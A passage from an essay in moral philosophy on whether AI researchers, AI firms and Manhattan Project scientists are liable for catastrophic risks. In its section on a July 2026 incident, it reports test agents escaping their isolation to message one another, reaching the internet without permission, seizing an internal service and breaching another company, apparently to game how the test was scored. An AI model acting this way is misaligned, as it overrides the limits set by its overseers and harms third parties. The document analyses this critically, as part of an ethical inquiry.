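The warnings grew starker in September, after OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems during a test in July. A researcher resigned from Anthropic, saying that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that a colleague who works on safety put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes another safety researcher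 who sees a "meaningful risk" that people will irreversibly lose control of AI in the very near term.

Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that the Anthropic colleague also said that "the risk from present models is low". Someone who works on a current product could accept both statements. She might reasonably think that the system she is about to release is safe, while knowing that it is a step towards one that may not be. Whether she is responsible for the later danger depends on how much her work contributes to it.

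On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down and let independent outsiders evaluate its models, according to Insider.gr's Greek summary of a Bloomberg article. OpenAI's chief executive agreed. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), published the same month, examines what would happen if AI systems took over the work of improving AI. Its 22 authors include one from OpenAI and two with positions at Anthropic.

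Companies also publish documents about particular systems. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites two general risk reports that Anthropic issued in February and August 2026. It also cites system cards, the reports that accompany new models, for two models that Anthropic described in April. The public version of the August report is redacted, so at least some people inside the company must know more about the risks than outsiders can.

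These warnings deserve some suspicion, because a company that says its product could end the world is also saying that the product is extraordinarily powerful, which may attract investors. One Google DeepMind researcher has said that people should be wary of her statements because an AI company pays her. But someone who resigns has nothing to sell, and it is hard to see why a company would invite outside inspectors merely to impress its customers.

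### How common are the four researchers?

Many AI researchers seem to think the danger is real and carry on with their work. In AI Impacts' latest survey, 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction or a similarly bad outcome. On another question, 63 per cent said that AI development at its current speed or faster would make them most optimistic about the next five years. If similar people answered both questions, at least 14 per cent of respondents must have given both answers, and the real overlap is probably larger.

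Not all of these people are risk-accepting researchers. Some may think that faster progress would make AI safer, and others may work on things unrelated to the danger. But the survey suggests that a large minority of AI researchers are willing to accept a risk that would be unacceptable in almost any other industry. O'Donovan and colleagues' figures also support this, although their 87 per cent includes people who never thought about extinction when they weighed the benefits against the risks.

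It is much harder to say how many researchers are lesser-evil researchers, because none of these surveys covered people's reasons for staying in their jobs. The best evidence is a series of interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research recorded with current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech article, summarises the twelve interviews that Palisade has published. One interviewee put the chance of extinction at about one in two. Another put it at 10 per cent or more and said he would leave if he didn't believe his work was directly reducing the risk.

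A researcher who thinks that his own work makes things safer sounds like a lesser-evil researcher, but he may not be one. If he is right, he isn't contributing to the threat, unless his work also helps his company build more dangerous systems. If he is wrong, he is like a well-founded or an unfounded researcher, depending on whether his evidence supports his belief.

The letter from July supports the lesser-evil researcher's factual claim to some extent, since it says that nobody can yet slow down the whole frontier. If one company stops and the others don't, the danger might remain much the same. But another of Palisade's interviewees told Reuters that the companies exaggerate the coordination problem and could stop by themselves. Both may be right, because a company that stops would at least not be causing the harm. The lesser-evil argument is probably popular in an industry where so many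 people say they fear one another's systems, but Palisade's sample can't show how popular. Palisade approached people through its own contacts, many of them work on safety, and those with something to say were the most likely to agree to an interview.

Well-founded researchers are probably very common among the people who answered O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, because the sample included scientists in other fields who only apply AI tools. Someone who uses a standard program to count cells under a microscope has excellent evidence that she won't cause a catastrophe. Many people at frontier companies may have evidence that supports the belief that they have made a dangerous kind of work safe, and on the responsibility account they are like Driver. But few of those who work on the most capable systems can have evidence showing that there was never any danger to guard against.

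We can't count the researchers with unfounded beliefs by asking them, because a person who knew that her evidence didn't support her belief would presumably give it up. We can't identify them from their answers either, because a low estimate may come from careful thought and a high one from reading too many alarming posts. We would need to know how each person reached her view, and the surveys contain almost no information about that. For the same reason, we can't learn from them how many researchers are culpably ignorant.

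The evidence shows that many researchers are aware of some danger, but it is too poor to sort them into types with any confidence. It can't establish what any particular researcher believes, so an outsider who inferred from a survey that an engineer was knowingly risking other people's lives would be guessing.

### Can anyone still say "I had no idea"?

A researcher who works on frontier models can hardly claim never to have heard that AI might cause a catastrophe, since her industry's leaders have signed a statement about it and many of her colleagues have asked for the means to slow down. A student who published one paper on image recognition could truthfully say she had never heard of the danger, and perhaps so could a new employee who maintains a frontier company's payroll software.

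She could still say that she heard the warnings but didn't believe them, and some researchers do have reasons not to. On the culpability account, this may protect her from liability if she came to her view honestly. On the responsibility account, it doesn't help much, because the warnings are credible enough to require precautions even from people who think they are exaggerated. On Quong's account, only her evidence counts, so her disbelief doesn't matter in itself.

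She might also mean that she had no idea this particular system was dangerous. That could easily be true, because large companies divide up their work and the person who trains a model may never see the tests that show what it can do. If the results were available and she didn't look, she is like the researcher with the unread safety report, but if her managers kept them from her, her evidence may have supported her belief.

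## Can an AI firm be culpable when its employees act in good faith?

When managers hide alarming test results from their staff, the managers are to blame. But a firm can also go ahead with a dangerous project when nobody hides anything, because the facts that would reveal the danger are scattered among people who each do their own job reasonably. On the culpability account, none of those people is liable to defensive harm. If the firm itself can be to blame, however, it may have lost rights that its employees keep.

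### The case for blaming firms

Peter French made an influential case for blaming firms in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979). He argued that a company has an internal decision structure, consisting of a chart that assigns people their roles and a set of rules for recognising which decisions are the company's. When people act within this structure, the company acts, for its own reasons. A director might vote to release a product because he wants to impress a colleague, but that isn't the company's reason for releasing it.

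Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group agency* (2011) that companies, churches and states are real agents, distinct from their members. Pettit had argued in *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007) that such groups are usually fit to be held responsible, because they face significant choices, can recognise the relative value of their options, and can choose accordingly. An AI company deciding whether to release a model seems to meet these conditions if it employs people to assess the danger and their assessment can stop the release.

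A company might try to escape responsibility by giving its safety staff no power to stop anything. Pettit could reply that the company could still change its procedures, and that keeping them would also be a significant choice.

He also thinks it isn't redundant to blame a company as well as the members who played a part, because the members may have excuses that the company lacks. Stephanie Collins develops the case further in *Organizations as Wrongdoers* (2023). She treats members as parts of an organisation, so the organisation's awareness of having done wrong can consist in its members' awareness.

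### Three reviewers and one release

List and Pettit's main argument that a group's judgements are more than a summary of its members' judgements relies on a puzzle called the discursive dilemma. Suppose an AI company has three reviewers and a policy of holding a release if, and only if, the model is dangerous and its safeguards are insufficient.

| | Is the model dangerous? | Are its safeguards insufficient? | Hold the release? |
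|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cleo | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Ben thinks the model is dangerous but the safeguards are sufficient, and Cleo thinks the model isn't dangerous. All three apply the policy correctly. But if the company adopts each majority view as its own, it judges that the model is dangerous, judges that the safeguards are insufficient, accepts a policy of holding back such models, and releases this one. A person who did that would be irrational, and reckless if the danger was serious.

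The conflict needn't be rare. Each reviewer can answer the first two questions in four ways, so three reviewers can answer in 64 ways. In 6 of these, one reviewer says yes to both questions and the other two each say yes to a different one, which produces the conflict. If every combination were equally likely, the company would contradict itself about 9 per cent of the time. In a very large panel the figure would approach 25 per cent, because each question would have an even chance of a majority while only about a quarter of the members would say yes to both. Real reviewers discuss the same evidence, so the actual frequency could be higher or lower.

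A better voting system won't remove the problem entirely. In 2002, List and Pettit proved that no method of combining judgements can always give complete and consistent answers if it accepts every combination of individually consistent views, gives every member equal influence and treats every question in the same way. A company that wants to be consistent has to relax one of these requirements. It could, for example, let the reviewers vote only on the first two questions and let the policy settle the third. It would then hold the release, although two of its three reviewers would have approved it.

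Voting on the separate questions can also be less cautious. Suppose the policy is to release a model only if its benefits are large and its risks are small. If the reviewers disagree in the same pattern, one majority will say the benefits are large and another will say the risks are small, so the company will release a model that two of its three reviewers think it should hold back.

### Is somebody always to blame?

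Individualists would say that only Ada, Ben and Cleo make judgements in this story, and that the company's "judgement" is a tally of theirs. If the procedure lets a dangerous model through, they would look for fault in the people who designed it, or in anyone who noticed the contradiction and kept quiet. Manuel Velasquez, a long-standing critic of the idea of corporate responsibility, argues that blame belongs to whoever forms the intention and carries it out, and that a company can do neither except through people.

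Strudler (2023), in *The Contours of Corporate Moral Agency*, argues that even if some groups are moral agents, it makes little sense to count corporations among them, and that states shouldn't prosecute corporations. *Responsibility of Groups* argues that groups can be fit for responsibility, but not in the full sense that individuals are. The traditional legal requirement of a guilty act and a guilty mind fits a person acting alone, and on this view it was never meant for groups.

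Individualists are right that we should look for people's mistakes first, since executives might be glad to let the company take the blame. Pettit's view doesn't excuse them, because he allows that a company and its members can both be responsible. But we may not find a guilty person. Perhaps the people who designed the voting procedure chose it because it was fair and had worked for years, and the reviewers never saw one another's answers. Individualists then have to say that nobody is to blame, although the company held all the votes and could have checked them for contradictions.

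The conclusion that nobody is culpable isn't absurd, because some disasters are nobody's fault. But it is harder to accept when the same company would have caught a similar contradiction in its financial accounts.

### What OpenAI knew before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity test that OpenAI was running. OpenAI says that it did not intend this. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had unintentionally been given impossible tasks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, thinks the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

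OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes several earlier warnings:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and found agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to agents in a cybersecurity test, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.
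- On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal software service. OpenAI took the service offline and added protections. The leaders responsible for responding to incidents didn't know about the message board or see the significance of the agents' communication.
- On 7 July, cybersecurity tests resumed, and the agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

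OpenAI connected its own agents with the breach on 20 July. It accepts that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response. That is a claim about what would have been best given all the facts. Whether the advice on 27 June was reasonable depends on what the on-call staff knew then, and OpenAI doesn't give the staff's reasons for the advice.

METR's investigation can't settle this either, so the account of who knew what comes from OpenAI alone. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, but OpenAI set the scope, which left out its own investigation of the incident. Nearly all the records they reviewed dated from 7 July or later, after the warnings. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's findings. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models.

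On that account, the case looks more like scattered knowledge than a voting paradox. One team had seen the message board in May, the responders had connected it with a test in June, and the leaders in July knew about the compromised service but not the board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that, according to OpenAI, training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting round obstacles in unintended ways. That could have happened without anyone wanting it or knowing about it.

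In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a US federal appeals court allowed a jury to treat a bank's knowledge as the sum of what its employees knew. On this approach, a company could know by early July that its AI agents were communicating, that some had reached the internet and that others had taken over an internal service, even if no employee knew all three facts.

A company isn't reckless just because its employees' combined knowledge would have revealed a risk, since nobody can consciously disregard a risk that nobody has recognized. It matters more why nobody combined the information. One company might have had no reason to expect its reporting system to fail. Another might have had excellent ways of telling leaders about falling revenue but poor ways of telling them about dangerous tests. The second company seems indifferent to other people's safety, even if each employee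 cares about it, and this indifference comes closest to a fault that belongs to the company alone.

The public evidence doesn't show which of these descriptions fits OpenAI. CyberScoop's report on the findings says the company attributed the breach to a systemic failure of alignment and security, which blames no individual. Axios reports that the Alabama attorney general's office has subpoenaed OpenAI, which is a demand for evidence and not a finding of wrongdoing.

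### Anthropic's commitment to pause

OpenAI's staff had to respond to something they hadn't planned, but Anthropic deliberately changed its safety policy in February 2026 and published its reasons. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that the company had previously committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time. The new version dropped this commitment but kept all the existing safeguards. It also requires Anthropic to publish regular reports on the risks of its models.

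Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies the change by citing a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. Anthropic still commits to delaying if it has a significant lead in building highly capable models and can't make a strong case that the risk is contained, or if all its competitors can make such a case and its own precautions fall short of theirs.

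Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting a separate trust. If the people involved followed a structure like this, then on French's view the company itself made the change, whatever any director privately thought.

People disagree about whether Anthropic broke a promise. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned in the text that it might do so if competitors didn't adopt similar commitments. He accepts that readers could easily get a different impression, which Williams and Freund think Anthropic failed to correct. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments.

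Whoever is right, this dispute is awkward for individualists. Anthropic first published its policy in 2023, and a company's staff and directors change. If a promise binds only the people who made it, their successors can't break it. For a company's commitments to mean much, something has to stay bound by them when the people change, and the obvious candidate is the company. Individualists could answer that directors inherit the duties of their office, as a new trustee does. That explains why the new directors should keep the promise, but individualists who say this come close to admitting that the promise was never just the old directors' own.

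Like the lesser-evil researcher, Anthropic argues that stopping alone could make things worse. Williams and Freund agree that the collective action problem is real, but they think that dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. On balance, they still prefer honesty about the constraints to a commitment that the company wouldn't follow.

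They also discuss culpable ignorance. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a danger threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. Even if nobody lied, reviewers who knew the consequences of a positive finding might ask for one more test, and a company could come to overlook a danger much as a researcher avoids an unwelcome report. Anthropic (2026) says that some of its models had approached thresholds without clearly passing them, and that it applied the stricter safeguards anyway.

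In November 2026, Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January. Dario Amodei said that no incident prompted the delay and described six weeks as substantial when leading American companies are often only months apart (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). The company also paused the general release of new advanced models (Scripps News, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). So a company can slow down somewhat on its own despite competition, although a six-week delay doesn't show that it could sustain an indefinite one.

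In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that announced the delay, Amodei (2026) says he thinks the size of the risk from AI depends heavily on the choices of the people who build it, and he rejects the idea that building it is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. On the responsibility account, a company that accepts this can hardly deny that it controls what it does. But withdrawing a commitment to pause doesn't itself threaten anyone, so it doesn't make anyone liable to defensive harm.

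### What a firm can lose

Suppose that a firm's work will cause a catastrophe unless somebody stops it. If the firm is a moral agent, it may be liable. If it isn't, it is more like a runaway machine, and stopping it doesn't require its consent. Halting the firm could then wrong only the people who depend on it. The state may therefore be able to act against a firm whether or not firms are moral agents.

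Firms have legal rights, such as the right to own property. But List and Pettit think the rights we give groups should depend on the interests of individual people, and a firm has no life to lose and feels no pain. The limit on what may be done to a liable firm is therefore much higher than the limit for a person.

On the responsibility account, a firm may be liable more readily than its staff, since its reports may describe a danger that many employees have never read about. Pettit's point about excuses suggests that, on the culpability account, a firm could be liable even if none of its employees were. On Quong's account, the firm's liability would depend on whose evidence counts. If its evidence includes everything its staff have learned, the firm may act as if the public had no rights even when no single employee acts that way.

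Thomson's account applies to the firm only if the firm can violate rights. Kamm's defence of that account restricts it to moral agents, so Thomson would have to answer the individualists before she could call the firm liable. She could still call the executives who direct the work liable, because her account doesn't require fault.

A fine imposed after the danger has passed punishes a firm or deters others, but it doesn't defend anyone from that danger. A daily penalty that ends when the firm complies could be defensive. A forced halt is the most direct defence, and it may burden the firm very little. If an inspector had known on 7 July what OpenAI's agents were about to do, keeping the tests suspended for another week would have prevented the breach and only delayed some results.

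Dissolving a firm is harder to justify. It would be unnecessary if a halt were enough, and it might not work, because the staff, computers and models could end up in another company. It would also remove the body best placed to maintain safeguards on systems already in use and to compensate anyone those systems had harmed.

### Counting the losses of blameless staff

Most of the burden on a firm ultimately falls on people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Victor, who can stop an attacker, Andy, only by throwing a grenade that will also injure Billy, a bystander. Narrow proportionality limits the harm to Andy. The harm to Billy needs a lesser-evil justification, and wide proportionality limits how much harm can be justified that way.

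If the firm is like Andy, its blameless staff seem to be like Billy. But Billy has a right not to be hit by a grenade, while an employee has no right to have her employer continue a project that is about to kill people. If the state halts the project and she loses her job, her loss should count, but it is easier to justify than an injury. If the state instead seized her savings or banned her from her profession, it would need a stronger justification, because it would be taking something that belongs to her.

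Many small losses don't obviously add up to a large one. A halt that cost ten thousand people a month's pay each would be serious, but most of us wouldn't let someone die to prevent it.

The choice of measure also affects who bears the burden. A firm might respond to a heavy fine by dismissing junior staff, whereas an order to stop work and keep paying wages would leave most of the burden on the firm and its shareholders. Shareholders may be blameless too, but like Otsuka's investor, they chose to gamble. If two measures would stop the danger equally well, the state should choose the one that puts less of the burden on people who aren't liable.

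### Does a firm's liability pass to its members?

Some theories would make employees liable because they belong to the firm, whatever their own contribution. Bazargan defends one such theory with a case called Redundant Lookout. Bob agrees to keep watch during a bank robbery that the gang would have carried out without him, but he immediately falls asleep. The robbers then threaten to kill a witness, and a passer-by can save the witness only by shooting Bob, which will make the others run away. Bob has contributed nothing to the threat, yet he seems to be a legitimate target. Bazargan's explanation, which draws on Christopher Kutz's work on complicity, is that Bob shares the gang's intentions because he means to do his part in the robbery.

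Employees also mean to do their part in a common project. If that is enough for liability, everyone who works on a dangerous system is liable for the threat it poses, including people whose work made no difference to that threat. But unlike the robbers, who set out to commit a serious crime, the employees set out to build something useful. Bob could also have expected that robbing a bank might lead to threats against witnesses. The theory is much more plausible if it covers only people who join a project knowing that it is wrong or likely to endanger others, but then it adds little to the other accounts' treatment of the risk-accepting researcher.

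It is also unclear how far a project extends. An engineer who trains a model intends to help build it, but a payroll clerk may intend only to pay people correctly. If the clerk's project is whatever her employer does, the theory makes almost anyone liable by association.

Bazargan-Forward, as he is now known, develops a different explanation in *Authority, Cooperation, and Accountability* (2022). Roughly, people who cooperate give one another authority over parts of what they do, so one person can decide what another will do. The person who decides can then be accountable for what the other does on her authority, even if she made no causal difference. In a firm, this kind of accountability falls mostly on people higher up. Executives would answer for work done on their instructions, and reviewers for releases they approved, but a junior engineer who follows instructions has little authority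 over anyone.

The theories differ about Ada, who voted to hold the release and lost. The view based on shared intention may make her liable along with everyone else, because she remains part of the project. On the view based on authority, it matters that she used her share of the panel's authority to try to stop the release. She did agree to a procedure that could overrule her, but it would be strange if serving on a safety panel and voting for caution made her easier to hold liable than a colleague who had refused to serve.

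## The Manhattan Project scientists as a test case

Ada, Ben and Cleo are imaginary, but during the Second World War some physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, did have to judge whether a test might destroy the world. Their work carried two dangers. The bomb might set fire to the atmosphere, which nobody wanted, or the government might use it on people, as intended. A scientist could be careful about one danger and careless about the other.

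### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

In July 1942, Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the project's laboratory at Los Alamos, gathered a few leading theorists at Berkeley to assess whether an atomic bomb was feasible. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) lists Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski among them. Teller asked what an atomic explosion would do to the air, which is mostly nitrogen. Two nitrogen nuclei release energy when they react. If the explosion made enough of them react, the heat might make nearby nuclei react too, and the reaction could spread around the world.

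In a 1991 interview that Horgan transcribes in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe described what followed. Oppenheimer went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe calculated whether the nuclei would react and found it "just incredibly unlikely". According to *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, in Nautilus, Compton and Oppenheimer were so worried about a German bomb that they pressed ahead while trying to work out the risk. Teller later gave the problem to Konopinski.

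Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the calculation in August 1946, a year after the Trinity test, the first atomic explosion. They compared the energy that reacting nitrogen would add to hot air with the energy that the air would lose as radiation. The reaction could spread only if the gains exceeded the losses. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the physicists deliberately overestimated the danger, for example by assuming that nuclei would react practically every time they collided. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature.

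The margin shrank at extremely high temperatures, which the three physicists found disquieting, but only bombs much larger than any then planned could produce such temperatures. In a passage quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, they added that even a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres wouldn't ignite the air, because hot electrons would pass their energy to light and cool the reaction.

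They saw a distant possibility that the air could burn in "some other less simple mode", and thought that even a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres might contaminate the whole world. They called further work "highly desirable" because their argument was complex and had little experimental support.

The evidence before the test was probably weaker than this. Teller told Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test, because the scientists' conclusions then relied on longer extrapolations from known facts. Bethe's public statements also became firmer with time. Time reported that he told a Senate committee that ignition "seems extremely unlikely". Bethe (1946) wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that calculations showed no danger from any bomb built or conceived on paper. In 1976 he wrote that ignition was "simply impossible", and physicists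 now agree. Bethe told Horgan that he had already been completely certain at Trinity and had worried only that the bomb might fail to go off.

Weapons calculations could go wrong, however. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Experiment in Annihilation*, the designers of an American hydrogen bomb expected four to six megatons from a test in March 1954 and got about fourteen. They had presumably made their best estimate, whereas Konopinski and his colleagues assumed the worst where they lacked measurements, so any error there would probably have led them to overestimate the danger. Worst-case assumptions still can't protect against a process that nobody has thought of.

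### Three in a million

The best-known and least reliable part of the story comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck about a conversation with Compton. She wrote that he told her he wouldn't have gone ahead if the chance of destroying the earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less.

Bethe said that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there had never been any such probability. He also told Horgan that Compton never saw the calculations. If so, it is unclear where Compton could have got his figure. But Bethe's memory wasn't perfect, since he placed Compton's interview about a decade too early. Inside Science, Horgan and Nautilus all trace the threshold to Buck's article, which appeared fourteen years after the test. Horgan gives it as one in three million, a risk nine times smaller than Buck's, which shows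 how easily such a number can change when repeated.

But we can ask whether someone who did use this threshold would have been justified. A risk of three in a million is less than a third of the risk that Frowe's driver imposes on a pedestrian. But the world had about 2.3 billion people in 1945, so the expected number of deaths would be about 7,000, without counting future generations. Nobody outside the project could object, because the work was secret. In Buck's account, Compton also said that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to run the chance of ending humanity, but anyone who sets a threshold above zero is prepared to run some chance of that.

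### The German bomb

The scientists built the bomb mainly because they feared that Germany would build one first. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, had thought of the bomb in early 1939 but tried to forget it, because he didn't believe scientists should make weapons of mass destruction. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he explains that Germany's invasion of Poland changed his mind. He wanted the Allies to be able to threaten retaliation if Hitler used a bomb, to make sure that nobody used one.

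There was hardly a race with Germany to build the bomb. According to the Nuclear Museum, the Germans had decided by the end of 1942 that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed. The Federation of American Scientists (1994) claims that British atomic scientists knew by the summer of 1943 that Germany wouldn't get a bomb, but that the Americans heard little of this and didn't accept it. Conclusive evidence came in November 1944, when an Allied intelligence mission under the physicist Samuel Goudsmit captured documents in Strasbourg. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes his later observation that this was eight months before the first bomb test.

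The news didn't reach everyone. Replying to Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, the historian Stan Norris writes that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, tried to limit its spread so that the scientists would keep working. In June 1945, a month after Germany surrendered, a committee of scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory said that they had lived in constant apprehension "to the last day of the European war". So in early 1945, two colleagues could have been working on the bomb for the same reason, although only one of them had evidence that the reason no longer applied.

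### One who left and many who stayed

Rotblat had suspected since he arrived at Los Alamos in early 1944 that the Germans couldn't manage such an enormous project, but he worried that they might find a shortcut. When he learned that they had given up, he resigned and, on Christmas Eve, sailed for Britain. *Rotblat Account* contains the explanation he published in 1985. He adds that he had been shocked in March to hear Groves say that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union.

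Wellerstein reports that Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, thinks Rotblat was partly pushed out of the project. The British had quarrelled with Groves over French scientists who wanted to go home to Paris, and it suited the head of the British mission to remove everyone who wasn't British. Rotblat also warned that he had left personal matters out of his account, and his wife was still in occupied Poland. None of this shows that he was insincere, as he could have had several reasons for leaving.

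Rotblat says the most common reason for staying was curiosity about whether the scientists' predictions would come true. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers. He says these groups together were a minority, and most scientists were content to let others decide how their work was used. Rotblat was reporting other people's motives forty years later, and he had left the project. But the CERN Courier also reports that few people at Los Alamos questioned whether to continue, although Germany was close to defeat and everyone knew that Japan couldn't make a bomb.

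The Chicago scientists had more time and distance for second thoughts than their colleagues at Los Alamos, as Arms Control Wonk's *The Franck Report* (2011) observes. According to Atomic Archive's *The Franck Report and Its Critics*, they became much more active after Compton briefed them on 2 June 1945. Nine days later, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), in *The Franck Report*, urged the government not to use the bomb on Japan without warning. They thought such an attack would start an arms race and destroy the trust needed for international control, and they doubted that the first bombs would break Japan's will to fight. They suggested demonstrating the weapon to the world on a desert or a barren island.

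They also wrote that scientists had been able to disclaim direct responsibility for how people used their earlier discoveries, but could no longer do so because the dangers of nuclear power were too great. Yet they didn't propose to stop work. They accepted that the government might use the bomb after a demonstration if the United Nations and the American public approved, and they considered how the country could extend its lead. Later that month, a government committee reaffirmed that it saw no alternative to using the bomb. Scientists who protested and kept building had done more than most, but their protest didn't delay the bomb.

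### Three physicists and four accounts

There are three types of physicist in this history, but the records are too thin to place any actual scientist in one with confidence. The first checks whether the bomb could ignite the atmosphere and judges the danger negligible. The second builds the bomb as a lesser evil than a German monopoly on it. The third keeps working on it after the threat of a German bomb has gone.

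Since the air could never have caught fire, the physicist who checked posed no threat of that kind, and the question of liability doesn't arise. Someone who had gone ahead without checking would have been reckless, but as harmless in this respect as the woman whose bullet was in the wrong chamber. To test the accounts, we have to suppose that the air could have caught fire in some way the calculation missed.

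On the responsibility account, the checker's liability then depends on how much doubt the calculation left. If it left none, he is like someone who opened up his phone and found no detonator. If he knew that some doubt remained, he is like Driver, who maintained her car and drove it despite the remaining risk. The request for further work in 1946 suggests that he is closer to Driver. On the culpability account he isn't liable, because he checked honestly and assumed the worst. He isn't liable on Quong's account either, since on his evidence the test was permissible even if no one had lost a right. Thomson's account is the harshest on him. He doesn't set off the bomb, but if his approval allows the test to go ahead, his causal contribution is more than minimal.

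Suppose a physicist works on the bomb to forestall Hitler, the bomb will kill civilians who have done nothing to lose their rights, and stopping the physicist would save them. If Germany had been about to get a bomb and only an Allied one could have prevented something worse, he might be like McMahan's pilot, whose justification defeats liability. But Germany had given up, so he is liable on the responsibility account. He isn't liable on the culpability account as long as his fear is reasonable, which it plausibly was in 1942. Quong would excuse him for the same reason. On Thomson's causal account, his fear doesn't affect whether he is liable.

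A scientist who believes in deterrence resembles the arrow-makers, Annabel and Annika, but they know what Andy will do with the arrows, whereas he hopes that nobody will ever use his weapon. This hope is a weak defence if he gives the weapon to a government he can't control. In 1944, such a scientist had some reason to ask whether the generals believed in deterrence too.

The physicist who stays may need a different justification. If he believes that the bomb will end the war with Japan and save more lives than it takes, he is again a lesser-evil builder, now trying to prevent a different evil. Saving American lives isn't enough by itself, because killing civilians to save soldiers is a lesser evil only if it saves far more people than it kills. Someone who counts only the lives on his own side is close to treating the civilians as if they had no rights, and Quong could hold him liable for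 that. A physicist who stays out of curiosity or for his career has nothing to weigh against the victims' rights, so he is liable on Quong's account and, if he knows what the bomb is for, on the culpability account too.

Those who left the decision to others are the hardest to judge. Arpaly could see indifference in their attitude. Rosen would excuse them unless they knew at some point that they were shirking a duty. On the responsibility account, a physicist's motive does not protect him from liability, but he is not liable if his work is justified given the facts.

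Someone who has left a project is in the same position as a researcher who has shut hers down, even if he contributed more than a colleague who arrived the week after he left.

### Are weapons scientists legitimate targets?

Meisels's *Assassination* (2014), published in Law and Philosophy, considers whether an enemy may attack weapons scientists, in light of the killings of several scientists in Iran's nuclear programme. Scientists are civilians in law, but many just war theorists extend part of a soldier's status to civilians who threaten others or are responsible for unjust threats. Munitions workers and factories also have less than full protection. Meisels concludes that weapons scientists "may in some cases be morally liable to direct harm", as well as legally liable to proportionate collateral damage, though she also recognises powerful moral arguments against assassination.

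The responsibility account supports this conclusion most easily. McMahan's *Targeted Killing* (2012) offers that account as one of two possible justifications for killing selected individuals. Even on that account, the killing must be a means of preventing harm or an unavoidable side effect of doing so.

That condition excludes most of the cases people have in mind. A project with thousands of staff can usually replace a scientist, so killing one of them may save nobody. Outsiders would also find it very hard to identify which scientists are liable. An enemy agent in 1944 could hardly have distinguished a scientist who wanted a deterrent and was about to resign from one who wanted to destroy a city.

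Another objection is that scientists should be immune even if they are liable. Critics argue that a scientist takes at most an indirect part in hostilities, and that the law has good reason to protect civilians however dangerous their work may be. Letting governments kill particular people away from the battlefield would also weaken the norm against murder, one of the most important we have, and governments would be likely to abuse such a rule. This objection seems right even if Meisels is right about liability.

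The argument for attacking weapons scientists depends on their making weapons for an unjust side. Researchers who build a general-purpose AI system in good faith aren't doing that, so the argument applies poorly to them. If their work is dangerous, a government can close the project without hurting anyone.

### Where the comparison with AI holds

The lesser-evil researcher's reasoning closely resembles the Manhattan Project's, since she also builds something dangerous because she fears who else might build it. The history suggests that such a reason can stop applying without most people noticing. The Germans gave up on building a bomb about two years before Rotblat resigned, and by then the project had acquired new purposes and thousands of staff. *Remembering Joseph Rotblat (born on this day in 1908)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends writing down in advance the circumstances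 in which one would leave. That seems sensible for anyone whose justification depends on what a rival is doing, because curiosity and a salary will still be reasons to stay after the justification is gone.

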